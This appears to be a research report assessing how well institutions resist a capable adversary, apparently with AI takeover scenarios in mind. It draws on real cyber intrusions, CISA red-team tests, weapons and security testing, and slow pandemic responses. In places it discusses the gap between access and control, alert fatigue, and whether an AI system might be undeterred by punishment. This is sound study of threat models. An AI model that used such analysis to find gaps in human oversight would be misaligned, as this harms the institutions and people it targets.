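Most of these intrusions achieved only access. Some had serious effects, but almost none gave the attacker lasting control. Spies and Volt Typhoon stayed in systems the longest, and none of them visibly stopped a service. Most of the attackers who did stop something revealed themselves by doing so. An adversary that wants power can therefore stay hidden for years while it prepares, but it loses most of that advantage once it acts.

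Control of a system is also harder to gain than access to it. The owners of the smaller Polish heat plant could walk up to their controllers and reset them. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare could only make its systems unusable, and the company could build new ones, though at great expense.

A possible exception is malicious code that stays in place because nobody removes it. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 industrial devices, and US agencies still find the code they left behind. The code has survived mostly because the owners maintained their devices poorly. It would be much stronger evidence of the attackers' control if the owners had repeatedly tried to remove it and failed.

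These cases cannot show that a more determined attacker would fail, though. The spies in the table were not trying to control anything, so their lack of control is little evidence of what they could have done. The Polish attack is a better test, because it hit many sites together and CERT Polska judged its aim to be purely destructive. It failed to interrupt supplies to customers, but it was one attack on one country, and unaffected companies and engineers were available to help.

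### How long intruders stay and who finds them

*Dwell time* is how long an intruder stays in a system before anyone notices. The best-known figures come from Mandiant's investigations. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Spies tend to go undetected much longer than criminals, a difference that overall averages obscure. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days before detection for both espionage and North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities. Intrusions with one espionage tool lasted 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in.

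Organisations have become better at noticing intruders for themselves. They were the first to detect 52 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43 per cent the year before. Outsiders such as the police or security companies gave the first warning in 34 per cent of cases, down from 43 per cent. In the remaining 14 per cent, the attackers announced themselves. Organisations that found the intruder themselves did so after a median of about nine days, compared with 25 days when an outsider told them.

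The long fall in dwell time probably overstates how much defences have improved. Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from them. Dwell time ends at that point, however poor the victim's detection is. The growth of ransomware since 2015 would therefore have shortened the median even if defences had not improved. The recent rise in dwell time also partly reflects a change in the mix of attackers, and Mandiant attributes it largely to spies and the North Korean workers.

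A short dwell time does not help if the attacker needs even less time. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to others who do the damage. Mandiant found that the median gap before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure measures an automated hand-off, not a complete attack, and such hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of investigations. In one case, the second group did not begin work by hand until about 70 minutes after the first infection, which is still much shorter than a dwell time of nine days.

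### What the record leaves out

Famous intrusions are a poor sample for judging how weak institutions are in general. Attacks that fail at the first step rarely become public, so the record omits most successful defences. Mandiant's figures have a similar problem, because they cover organisations that had an incident serious enough to call in investigators.

News reports of successful break-ins don't show how often attacks succeed. Ten serious break-ins at water companies in a year could be the result of twenty serious attempts, half of which succeeded, or of 10,000 attempts, of which only one in a thousand did.

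Undetected intrusions have the opposite effect. If ten more attackers got in unnoticed, the success rate in the second case would double to one in 500. Nobody knows how many such intrusions there are, but the stays of a year or more suggest that the number could be large. Statistics on dwell time leave out spies who were never detected, so they probably overstate how easy the typical spy is to catch.

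These biases affect the table unequally. An intruder who only reads email can remain undetected for years, but customers notice when petrol stations run dry or pharmacies cannot process prescriptions. The public record therefore misses many more cases of access than of serious effect. The undiscovered cases would mostly add to the access column, which strengthens the evidence for a gap between the two.

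An attack with physical effects can still be mistaken for an accident, as happened at the smaller Polish heat plant. Maintenance was under way when the turbine stopped, so the plant first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened. The attackers had wiped several devices, but an old version of one router's software had kept a record of their logins. Other small failures that owners blamed on accidents may well have been attacks, but an undetected attack is a much less plausible explanation for a long outage that many people investigate.

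Surveys can include organisations that never made the news, but their definitions are often loose. Infosecurity reports that the consultancy Bridewell found 95 per cent of British critical infrastructure providers had suffered a breach in the year to March 2025. Bridewell sells security services, and a "breach" could be anything from one infected laptop to the loss of a control room. If the figure is even roughly right, it suggests that attackers very rarely stop critical services, even though they very often get some access to the organisations that provide them.

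How much a low success rate protects society depends on what the attacker needs. For a criminal who will take money from anyone, one success in 500 low-effort attempts may be enough. The manufacturing company in the Polish attack seems to have been a victim of this kind, since CERT Polska found no link between it and the other targets. An attacker who must disable a particular power station, or hundreds at once, needs a much higher success rate. Authorised tests are a better way to estimate success rates, because the defenders know how many attempts the testers made.

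### Ordinary weaknesses or exceptional skill

Most of these intruders did not need much brilliance to get in, so the cases are relevant to whether a merely adequate plan of attack would work. Colonial Pipeline, Change Healthcare and the Polish wind and solar farms all lacked multi-factor authentication on remote logins. The Norwegian dam reportedly had weak login details, and the Iranian-affiliated attackers found controllers that should not have been on the open internet.

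Kutscher (2026), drawing on Mandiant's much larger set of cases, likewise writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

After a break-in, investigators can nearly always find a neglected precaution, but it is hard to know whether it would have changed the result. The Polish attack offers a comparison, because a control computer at some of the wind and solar sites had a password other than the default. The attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. They also failed twice to log in to the smaller heat plant's firewall. But they repeatedly logged in to a router at one wind farm even though the installers had replaced its default password, and CERT Polska could not determine whether they had obtained the new password or used a flaw in the router.

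The sensible limits on security spending that Gordon and Loeb describe do not easily explain the remaining default passwords. Changing a password costs very little, although finding every old device at dozens of unstaffed sites may cost more. CERT Polska notes that one type of device would have disabled its default account automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

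The attackers in the Polish case were not especially careful either. At the manufacturing company, they used a file-destroying program that was slower than a simpler method would have been, apparently because the part meant to speed it up slowed it down. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote that part. The plan was still good enough to damage equipment at 30 or more sites.

The attackers' skill clearly mattered in some cases. The SolarWinds spies compromised a supplier and then stayed hidden for months, including from organisations with good security teams. The group that stole Microsoft's email has been active for more than twenty years, and nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Even in the Polish case, the attackers reached the smaller heat plant through a private mobile network, a route CERT Polska had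 never seen used in a real attack, before finding a default password there.

There is also evidence that attackers often find flaws before anyone can repair them. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all *zero-days*, meaning that attackers used them before the maker released a repair. Mandiant's sister team at Google estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before a repair was available, compared with 63 days afterwards in 2018. It would be unfair to count every such intrusion as the customer's failure, because the customer may have had no repair to install.

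A company that cannot stop the first entry is still responsible for what happens next, because it may be able to limit how far the intruder gets and how long it stays. The large Polish heat plant did this when its security software stopped the destruction, though a better attacker might have disabled that software first. The plant had also missed or failed to act on signs of intruders for months beforehand, and a better defender would probably not have needed the software.

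## How often authorised testers get through

A *red team* is a group of authorised testers who attack an organisation to measure its defences. Red-team results include failed attacks, which the public record of intrusions leaves out.

An audit checks an organisation against a list of requirements, such as whether a building has a working alarm and a written plan that names somebody to respond. A red team breaks in to see whether anybody responds. It usually has a goal, such as reaching a particular server, and only a handful of people inside the organisation know about the exercise. The exercise can therefore test things that are hard to put on a list, such as whether an analyst on the night shift reads the alert and feels able to act on it.

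### The same attack on two organisations

In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advisory AA26-237A about two tests it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods. It tested an organisation in government services and a water utility. Both had asked for the test (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*).

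At the government-services organisation, the testers took over four workstations, then the whole internal network, and then every sensitive system on their list. They read the security staff's email and watched their screens to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and found that nobody had.

The organisation's software had raised alerts. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the alerts from the testers' intrusion. They eventually looked at some of the testers' activity, but could not work out who owned the affected system or what it was for, and dismissed the alerts as false alarms. The organisation had several security teams with different tools, and none could see what the others saw. It had no written procedure for passing problems upwards,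 so analysts who were unsure tended to wait.

At the water utility, three employees clicked on the testers' malicious links. Each click produced only a medium-severity alert, but security staff cut off the three machines after about ten, two and twenty minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). This ended the attack, so the utility's IT staff ran the testers' program on a chosen computer to see what an intruder could do from inside. From there, the testers took over this network as well and could read every employee's email. They also found a route towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, but security staff isolated the machine the testers were using.

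WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), written for the water industry, attributes the utility's advantage to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not to a bigger budget. If this is right, the comparison comes close to measuring a defence shortfall directly. The other organisation had already paid for software that detected the attack, and mainly lacked a way to filter the alerts, a record of who owned what, and permission to act. But two organisations are too few to isolate the cause, since they surely differed in other ways. The utility fell short too, because it kept some passwords in readable text and some of its accounts lacked multi-factor authentication.

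CISA's testers took over one of two organisations' networks when they started from outside, and both when they started from inside. Reporting only that they took over both would be true but misleading. The result from inside is more relevant to an adversary that can recruit an employee, or that already runs on the company's own computers, as in one of Karnofsky's scenarios.

The utility's quick response is also less conclusive than it looks, because a security team that caught only 37 per cent of intrusions would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. A real attacker could try again a month later with a different message.

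### CISA's earlier tests

CISA described three similar tests in 2023 and 2024. The table sets them beside the two from 2026.

| Organisation | Conditions | Furthest point the testers reached | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure organisation, tested in 2022 | Requested, three months | Whole network, but neither of two sensitive target systems | Reacted to 3 of 13 deliberate provocations |
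| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | No notice, five months before the testers revealed themselves | Whole network and part of a partner's | No effective response |
| Infrastructure organisation, reported in 2024 | Requested, about three months | Whole network and some sensitive systems, but no industrial devices | Removed much of the testers' access after a warning |
| Government-services organisation, reported in 2026 | Requested | Whole network and every sensitive target system | No effective response |
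| Water utility, reported in 2026 | Requested, with a foothold provided after the first attempts failed | Whole network and all employees' email | Stopped the first attack within 20 minutes |

The testers took over the internal network in all five cases, and the organisation had to let them in first in only one of them. But they didn't get all the way into the industrial equipment or specially protected systems in any of the three tests where these were clearly separate from the office network.

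The organisation in the 2022 test was not careless. CISA (2023) found no easily exploitable weakness among the organisation's more than three million internet addresses, and could not crack any of 610 service account passwords. The testers had to write tailored emails to seven employees, two of whom were fooled. A request for a second proof of identity later kept the testers out of one of two sensitive systems, and they ran out of time before carrying out a plan to reach the other.

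CISA's summary says that this organisation did not detect the testers at any point, even when they tried to provoke a response. But the detailed results list reactions to three of the 13 deliberate provocations: the organisation isolated one computer for examination, antivirus software removed one file, and four employees reported a pretend ransomware attack. CISA reported no reaction to the other ten. A test described as undetected can therefore include some detection, so it is worth checking what the testers mean by the word.

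The federal agency had no warning of its test, which makes the result more realistic. CISA reports that the testers first got in through a web server that the agency had not updated, and later reached its Windows network by tricking an employee with an email. Security software caught several of their tools, including the program used in the email attack, but staff did not always check the alerts. Some system administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network without telling the security team. The testers saw this and moved elsewhere. At one point a fault in the testers' software sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it.

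The agency's defenders were used to catching an internal red team that relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of their detection. An organisation that often tests itself may therefore get better mainly at catching its own testers.

The third test, which CISA published in November 2024 as *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, is harder to score. The testers' emails failed because of a security measure they had not known about. They then got in through a back door that an earlier authorised tester had apparently left behind, and reported it to the organisation. This warning started a hunt, and over several weeks the defenders removed the testers from all but four machines. The two sides then agreed that the defenders would stand down so that the exercise could continue. What the testers achieved after that is weak evidence of how they would have done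 against active defenders.

On the other hand, the defenders might never have begun the hunt without the warning. Removing the testers from one server would also have meant shutting it down, and hundreds of systems depended on it. An organisation may have to cause much of the disruption itself to regain control of its network, as Colonial Pipeline did.

CISA publishes tests that offer lessons to others, so these five are not a random sample. A larger set comes from CISA's Risk and Vulnerability Assessments, a separate programme that looks for weaknesses. CISA (2024) counts 143 of these in the 2023 fiscal year, though CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives 145. The latter reports a success rate for each method of attack, but these rates alone don't show how often an attacker who can try every method will get in. If each of ten methods works at 20 per cent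 of organisations, an attacker who can try all ten will get into about 89 per cent of organisations when the methods succeed independently, but only 20 per cent when the same organisations are weak against everything.

### American weapons

The US armed forces test weapons against computer attack during development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in 2018. CyberScoop quotes GAO's finding that between 2012 and 2017 testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all weapon systems" under development. The quoted finding does not include a count, and GAO could not name the weapons because the details are secret.

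The results behind that phrase vary a great deal. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another test, described in Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?*, a team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue, which is far less serious than firing the weapon. A third system kept out remote users but not insiders or people nearby, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Weapon Systems Easily Hacked*. Counting all three as successful attacks gives a high success rate that is a poor guide to what an enemy abroad could do.

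The officials in charge of the weapons dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. That objection may be fair where the testers started with inside access. But GAO found that the testers used relatively simple tools and went largely unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. It also thought the known weaknesses were probably a small part of the total, because the military had not tested every programme or tried the full range of attacks.

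In the 2018 fiscal year, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), said that its red teams were more often struggling to get into military networks or stay there. But it judged that defences were not improving faster than potential attackers were. In 2023, DOT&E reported that relatively simple attacks by radio had caused "critical mission disruptions".

The quality of the testers has been a persistent problem. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering 2019, described a widening gap between the skills of military red teams and those of hostile states. Robert Behler, then head of DOT&E, suggested that this could give the owners of military systems false confidence, as Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019) reports. Three years later, DOT&E still said the teams lacked the staff and money to imitate a state fully. Oversight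 may since have weakened. GAO found in 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how broadly and deeply DOT&E can oversee weapons testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

### Airports, public buildings and nuclear sites

The most quoted failure rate comes from physical security. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Two years later ABC reported a failure rate of roughly 80 per cent in a new round of tests. The government keeps the full results secret, so both figures come from leaks.

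A former head of the screening agency had complained that such testers were "super terrorists", who knew its procedures in detail and could design each hidden object to defeat them. If so, the 2015 figure is a good estimate of how often a well-informed attacker would get through, but probably too high for an ordinary one. It also covers only getting a weapon past a checkpoint, which does not give an attacker control of an aircraft. Since 2001, aircraft have had reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who are likely to fight back.

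GAO has tested the guards at federal buildings in much the same way. In 2009 its investigators reported carrying bomb components into all ten of the high-security buildings they tested. In 2024 it reported that guards had missed banned items, such as a baton or pepper spray, in about half of 27 tests. The two rounds used different objects and buildings, so the lower failure rate doesn't establish that the guards had improved.

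The number of tests is also small. If the buildings had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be consistent with any true success rate above about 74 per cent. Success in about half of 27 cases would be consistent with a rate anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 per cent. Even the 70 airport tests leave a range of about 88 to 99 per cent.

Nuclear power plants face the most elaborate tests. Mock attackers with laser-tag weapons assault the plant while its guards try to stop them. In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the American plants that took part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission toughened the programme after the attacks of September 2001, and has since reported far fewer failures.

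Some of that improvement is probably real, because the plants added guards, barriers and weapons. But the attackers succeed only if they reach and destroy, in simulation, a full set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor's core. The regulator also fixes the size and skill of the attacking force in advance, and the plant knows roughly when to expect it. For some years the industry hired the mock attackers from Wackenhut, a company that also guarded many of the plants, so its staff were in effect testing their colleagues.

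Real intruders, not testers, broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee early on 28 July 2012. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the building that holds much of America's weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans on it and hit it with hammers. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that guards had grown used to false alarms, that cameras had been broken for months, and that officers who heard the hammering mistook it for maintenance work.

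As at the government-services organisation in CISA's 2026 test, the equipment detected the intruders, but staff explained the signal away because most earlier signals had been false alarms. Y-12 is therefore some evidence that red teams find weaknesses that also matter outside exercises. In 2004 the inspector general judged the results of a 2003 exercise at the site unreliable, because two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks shortly beforehand.

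The Y-12 break-in also shows that intruders can get into a site without coming close to controlling it. The activists had no means of entering the building, moving the uranium or holding the site, though their intrusion did lead the government to suspend nuclear operations there for a time.

### No punishment and no rules

Tests probably overstate how often the average physical intruder would succeed, because testers don't risk prison if they are caught. That risk keeps many people who could break into a federal building from trying, and those who do try must spend effort on not getting caught. The bias is smaller for computer attacks, because the intruder is often in a country that won't extradite them. It disappears for people who accept the punishment, like the activists at Y-12, who expected to be arrested. The threat of prison might not deter an AI system either.

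Testers also get advantages that real attackers must obtain for themselves. The organisation may tell them which systems matter, give them a foothold or order its defenders to stand down. CISA's tests include an example of each.

Real attackers can do many things that testers cannot, such as bribing or threatening an employee, or damaging one system to distract attention from another. Nextgov's *Vulnerabilities Plague 'Entire Generation' of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that one Pentagon team had to stop because it was afraid of damaging the weapon. CISA's teams twice told an organisation about the weakness they had used to get in, which a spy would have kept secret.

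Time is probably the largest advantage real attackers have over testers. CISA usually gives its testers about three months, and in 2022 that limit saved at least one of the two target systems. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for at least five years. Real attackers can also follow connections between organisations, as CISA's team did when it moved from the federal agency to a partner. CISA says ordinary assessments and audits rarely test these routes, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns the network.

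The effect of volunteering on the results is less clear. Organisations that ask for a test may care more about security than most, in which case the typical organisation is worse, or they may suspect a problem. The federal agency did not volunteer and was among the worst of the five, but one case is not enough to show which effect is stronger.

The biases affect different claims, so they do not simply cancel out. The tests probably give a fair or even low estimate of how often a skilled and patient attacker could get into an organisation's ordinary computers, which supports the premise that an intelligent adversary can find the gaps. They are poor evidence about whether the attacker could keep what it had taken, because they normally end before the owners make a serious attempt to throw the intruders out. In the 2024 test, which came nearest to including such an attempt, the defenders had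 reduced the testers' access to four machines before they agreed to stop.

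## Slow and divided responses to pandemics

The COVID-19 pandemic put whole governments under strain for more than two years, whereas a red team tests one organisation for a few months. Official inquiries have since examined the governments' decisions week by week. The main weaknesses they describe are that governments acted late even when they had good reason to act, and that authority was too divided for anyone to make them act together.

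### From warning to action

Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the outbreak on 30 December, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), and the first American diagnosis came on 20 January. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, then its highest formal alert.

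At its members' request, the WHO later set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review how the pandemic had been handled. The panel concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the international procedures for reporting and declaring an emergency were much too slow. The doctors had been quick, but the formal declaration took another month. Too many governments then spent a further month taking what the panel called a "wait and see" approach. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's verdict that February 2020 was "a lost month", when governments could have curtailed the epidemic. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March. Britain began advising people to keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the WHO's declaration.

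The panel says that governments should take precautions against a fast-moving new virus before they are certain, because waiting for certainty means acting too late. Its criticism therefore does not depend on knowing how the pandemic turned out, though February is easier to call a lost month now than it was at the time. Officials did not yet know how readily people without symptoms spread the virus, and several earlier alarms about new diseases had come to much less than experts feared.

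The delay resembles what happened at the government-services organisation in CISA's 2026 test, because in both cases detection worked better than the response. In the test, software raised the alert and staff dismissed it.

### A test from one small laboratory

In January 2020 the CDC assigned its laboratory for related coronaviruses to develop an American test for the COVID-19 virus. This research laboratory had two or three scientists, a budget of at most $300,000 a year and no procedures for manufacturing tests. On 15 January its lead scientist told managers that the work would need about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza division, whose laboratory produces a flu test every year. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) that the CDC had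 no established process for moving staff and space to a small laboratory in an emergency, and provided very little of either.

The CDC sent out test kits in early February, before it had finished its quality checks. Within days, some public health laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work properly. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal CDC review found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and decided not to recall it. Until public laboratories could verify the kit, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients. A reliable version followed in late February.

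The HHS Office of Inspector General also credits the CDC with having a working test within two months of China publishing the virus's genome, which the CDC says was faster than for earlier diseases. The CDC's defence still fell clearly short, because the agency already had the people and procedures that the small laboratory needed.

### The exercise that came first

American officials had rehearsed a very similar crisis a few months earlier. Crimson Contagion, a series of HHS exercises, ended with a simulation on 13–16 August 2019, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). In the scenario, travellers spread a new influenza from China around the world, and officials from more than a dozen federal agencies and several states had to respond. An online summary, *Crimson Contagion*, gives the imagined toll as 110 million Americans infected, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000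 dead.

A draft report from October 2019 described many of the problems that soon appeared in reality. Government Technology, citing the New York Times, notes widespread confusion among federal agencies. Participants were unsure which agency was responsible for what, and the government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic. HuffPost, also drawing on the Times, reports that the Trump administration then did little to act on many of these lessons.

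The draft came less than three months before the outbreak in Wuhan, so it would be unfair to expect the government to have fixed everything. Congress usually takes longer than that to approve more money, but officials should have been able to agree in that time on who was in charge of what. They also had plans to start from. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found that the main federal agencies had already developed a range of joint plans for biological emergencies.

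Crimson Contagion was also unlikely to expose the weakness that delayed the coronavirus test. The exercise simulated an influenza pandemic, and the CDC had a laboratory experienced with influenza, but the job of making the coronavirus test went to a laboratory that had never made a test kit. An institution can therefore learn a lot from an exercise and still fail at something the exercise did not include.

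### What a delay costs

Early in an epidemic, each infected person infects several others, so the number of cases grows by a constant factor in each period. If cases double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by

2<sup>d/T</sup>

If cases double every three days, waiting 14 days multiplies them by 2<sup>14/3</sup>, or about 25, so an outbreak of 400 cases grows to about 10,000. The multiplier depends heavily on how fast the virus is spreading.

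| Cases double every | After 5 days' delay | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 4 times as many | 7 times | 49 times |
| 3 days | 3.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 7 days | 1.6 times | 2 times | 4 times |

Three days is a reasonable estimate of how long COVID-19 cases took to double early in the pandemic. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates that each infected person in Germany infected 0.41 others a day, while 12 per cent of infected people recovered each day. The difference gives a doubling time of roughly two and a half days. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, reports that moving Germany's restrictions by five days would have changed total cases at least threefold. It also cites a Chinese model that gives about 41,000 cases if the authorities had acted five days earlier and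 352,000 if they had acted five days later. That is a factor of 8.6 over ten days, or a doubling about every 3.2 days.

These are counts of cases, and growth never continues at that pace for long because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. The best-known estimate of deaths comes from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry. According to RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025), the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, said that imposing the first lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

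If the epidemic had kept doubling every three days, a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by about five. The inquiry's figure implies that the delay only about doubled them, probably because the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had slowed the virus before the lockdown began.

The inquiry's estimate comes from a model, so it depends on how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown. It also covers only the period up to July 2020. Some of the people saved by an earlier lockdown would have caught the virus that winter instead, although others would have survived until a vaccine arrived. But the estimate has a great advantage over most measures of a defence shortfall, because the government clearly had the means to lock down earlier. It imposed the lockdown a week later with the same police, laws and hospitals.

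The inquiry also thinks that voluntary distancing and isolation before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. If so, Britain's delay led to a lockdown it could have avoided, as well as more deaths.

Some evidence suggests that timing mattered less. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order changed how long cases and deaths took to peak by only about one day, although the effect was larger in the regions that acted last. This is weak evidence against the estimates of deaths, because the time to a peak does not show how high the peak was.

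### Whether preparedness scores predicted results

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, was the best-known attempt to identify in advance which countries had strong or weak defences against pandemics. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems and international commitments, and on wider political and social risks. The first edition ranked the United States first and Britain second.

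Early results seemed to count against the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with reported deaths up to July 2020 and found a weak correlation of 0.31 in the wrong direction, with better-prepared countries reporting more deaths. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.) Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain for longer. The correlation was 0.52 at first, disappeared by the end of 2020, and had reached −0.55, in the expected direction, by July 2021.

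Part of the explanation is that prepared countries are better at counting their dead. They also tend to be richer and so have older populations, and the virus was far more likely to kill older people. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the paradox to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected first for missing data, which reduced the positive link between the index and deaths to roughly zero, and then for age, which made the link negative.

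The most ambitious defence of the index is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023). It used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above that of a normal year, so that a country would not appear to have done well merely because it tested few people. For each of 183 countries, it divided the estimated excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower ratios, with a correlation of −0.39, but the index accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

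Even this result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their source for excess deaths with estimates from the WHO or The Economist, which rely more on officially reported deaths. Some of the researchers also work for the organisations behind the index. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, among 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately, so the index may mostly measure wealth and good government.

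Among the index's components, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with excess deaths in the data of Ledesma and colleagues, compared with only −0.12 for rehearsing response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The United States ranked first in the index but 41st out of 57 high-income countries on excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame this on states' differing strategies, rules that slowed the use of diagnostic equipment, and mixed messages from officials.

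PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted fewer excess deaths in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with excess deaths in island countries. Several islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, an option the index hardly took into account.

Preparedness probably helped a little. The scores measured what a country had much better than they predicted whether its leaders would use it in time.

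### The institutions that were fast

Vaccine development during the same pandemic was one of the fastest defensive efforts in history. Scientists in China released the virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine. On 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome's release, Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Few people had expected one so soon. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, from May 2020, noted that there was still no vaccine for the related virus SARS and expressed little optimism about one for COVID-19 "in the foreseeable future".

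The developers could move so quickly because researchers had already spent years on similar coronaviruses and on the technology behind the first vaccines. Governments also bought doses before they knew which vaccines would work, so companies could build factories while the trials were still running.

The rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines is strong evidence that human institutions are not always slow, but weaker evidence that they can stop a fast attack. Moderna designed its vaccine in days, and testing, production and approval took the rest of the year. An adversary that needed only weeks would have finished its attack long before vaccination began.

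Some governments also responded quickly from the start. South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States. Its health officials met test manufacturers a week later, and the country's regulator approved a company's test on 4 February, while the CDC's laboratory was still checking its own kit. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. Ledesma and colleagues found that Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest age-adjusted excess deaths, and they credit New Zealand's results to strong leadership, clear communication and quick approval of new tools.

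The Independent Panel compared 28 countries and found that the successful ones identified suspected cases quickly, traced their contacts and gave people somewhere to isolate, according to Independent.lk's *The Covid-19 pandemic was preventable, report depicts*. These measures required no new science. South Korea and Taiwan had changed their laws and agencies in response to painful recent experience of SARS or the related disease MERS, so their officials had less left to decide in January 2020.

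Experience probably also made them more willing to risk a false alarm. Suppose early precautions against a new disease cost £1 billion and would prevent an epidemic costing £200 billion. The precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of an epidemic is above one in 200. A government that followed this rule could be wrong 199 times in 200 and still be acting sensibly, but voters and newspapers would see a long series of expensive mistakes. After the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out to be mild, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. Officials who expect such criticism have a strong personal reason to wait for proof.

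The main difference between the fast institutions and the slow ones may be how much harm an unnecessary precaution does. Analysts at the water utility in CISA's test could disconnect a suspicious machine without asking anybody, and a mistake would have lost one employee an hour's work. A prime minister who closes schools unnecessarily faces far worse consequences. Institutions find it harder to act quickly when their precautions are expensive and visible, and these institutions often have the most to defend.

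### One authority or many

Divided authority slowed the response to COVID-19. The WHO could recommend measures but not order them, and governments competed for masks and later for vaccines. American states followed different strategies, so a strict state could still import cases from a lax neighbour. Keeping a virus out of a region is close to what Hirshleifer called a weakest-link problem, in which the member that does least sets the level of protection for everyone, and a single authority over the whole region would have helped.

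But the failure of the American COVID-19 test came from too little division of responsibility. A small CDC laboratory made a faulty kit, and public laboratories across the country depended on it, so testing was delayed nationwide. On 29 February 2020, the Food and Drug Administration began allowing qualified laboratories to use their own tests before it had reviewed them. If it had done so a month earlier, the CDC's mistake would have delayed testing much less.

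Vaccine development was closer to a best-shot problem, and division was a great advantage because many teams tried different designs. The drug company Merck and the University of Queensland both abandoned candidates, which did little harm because others succeeded. A single world authority might have chosen a design that failed.

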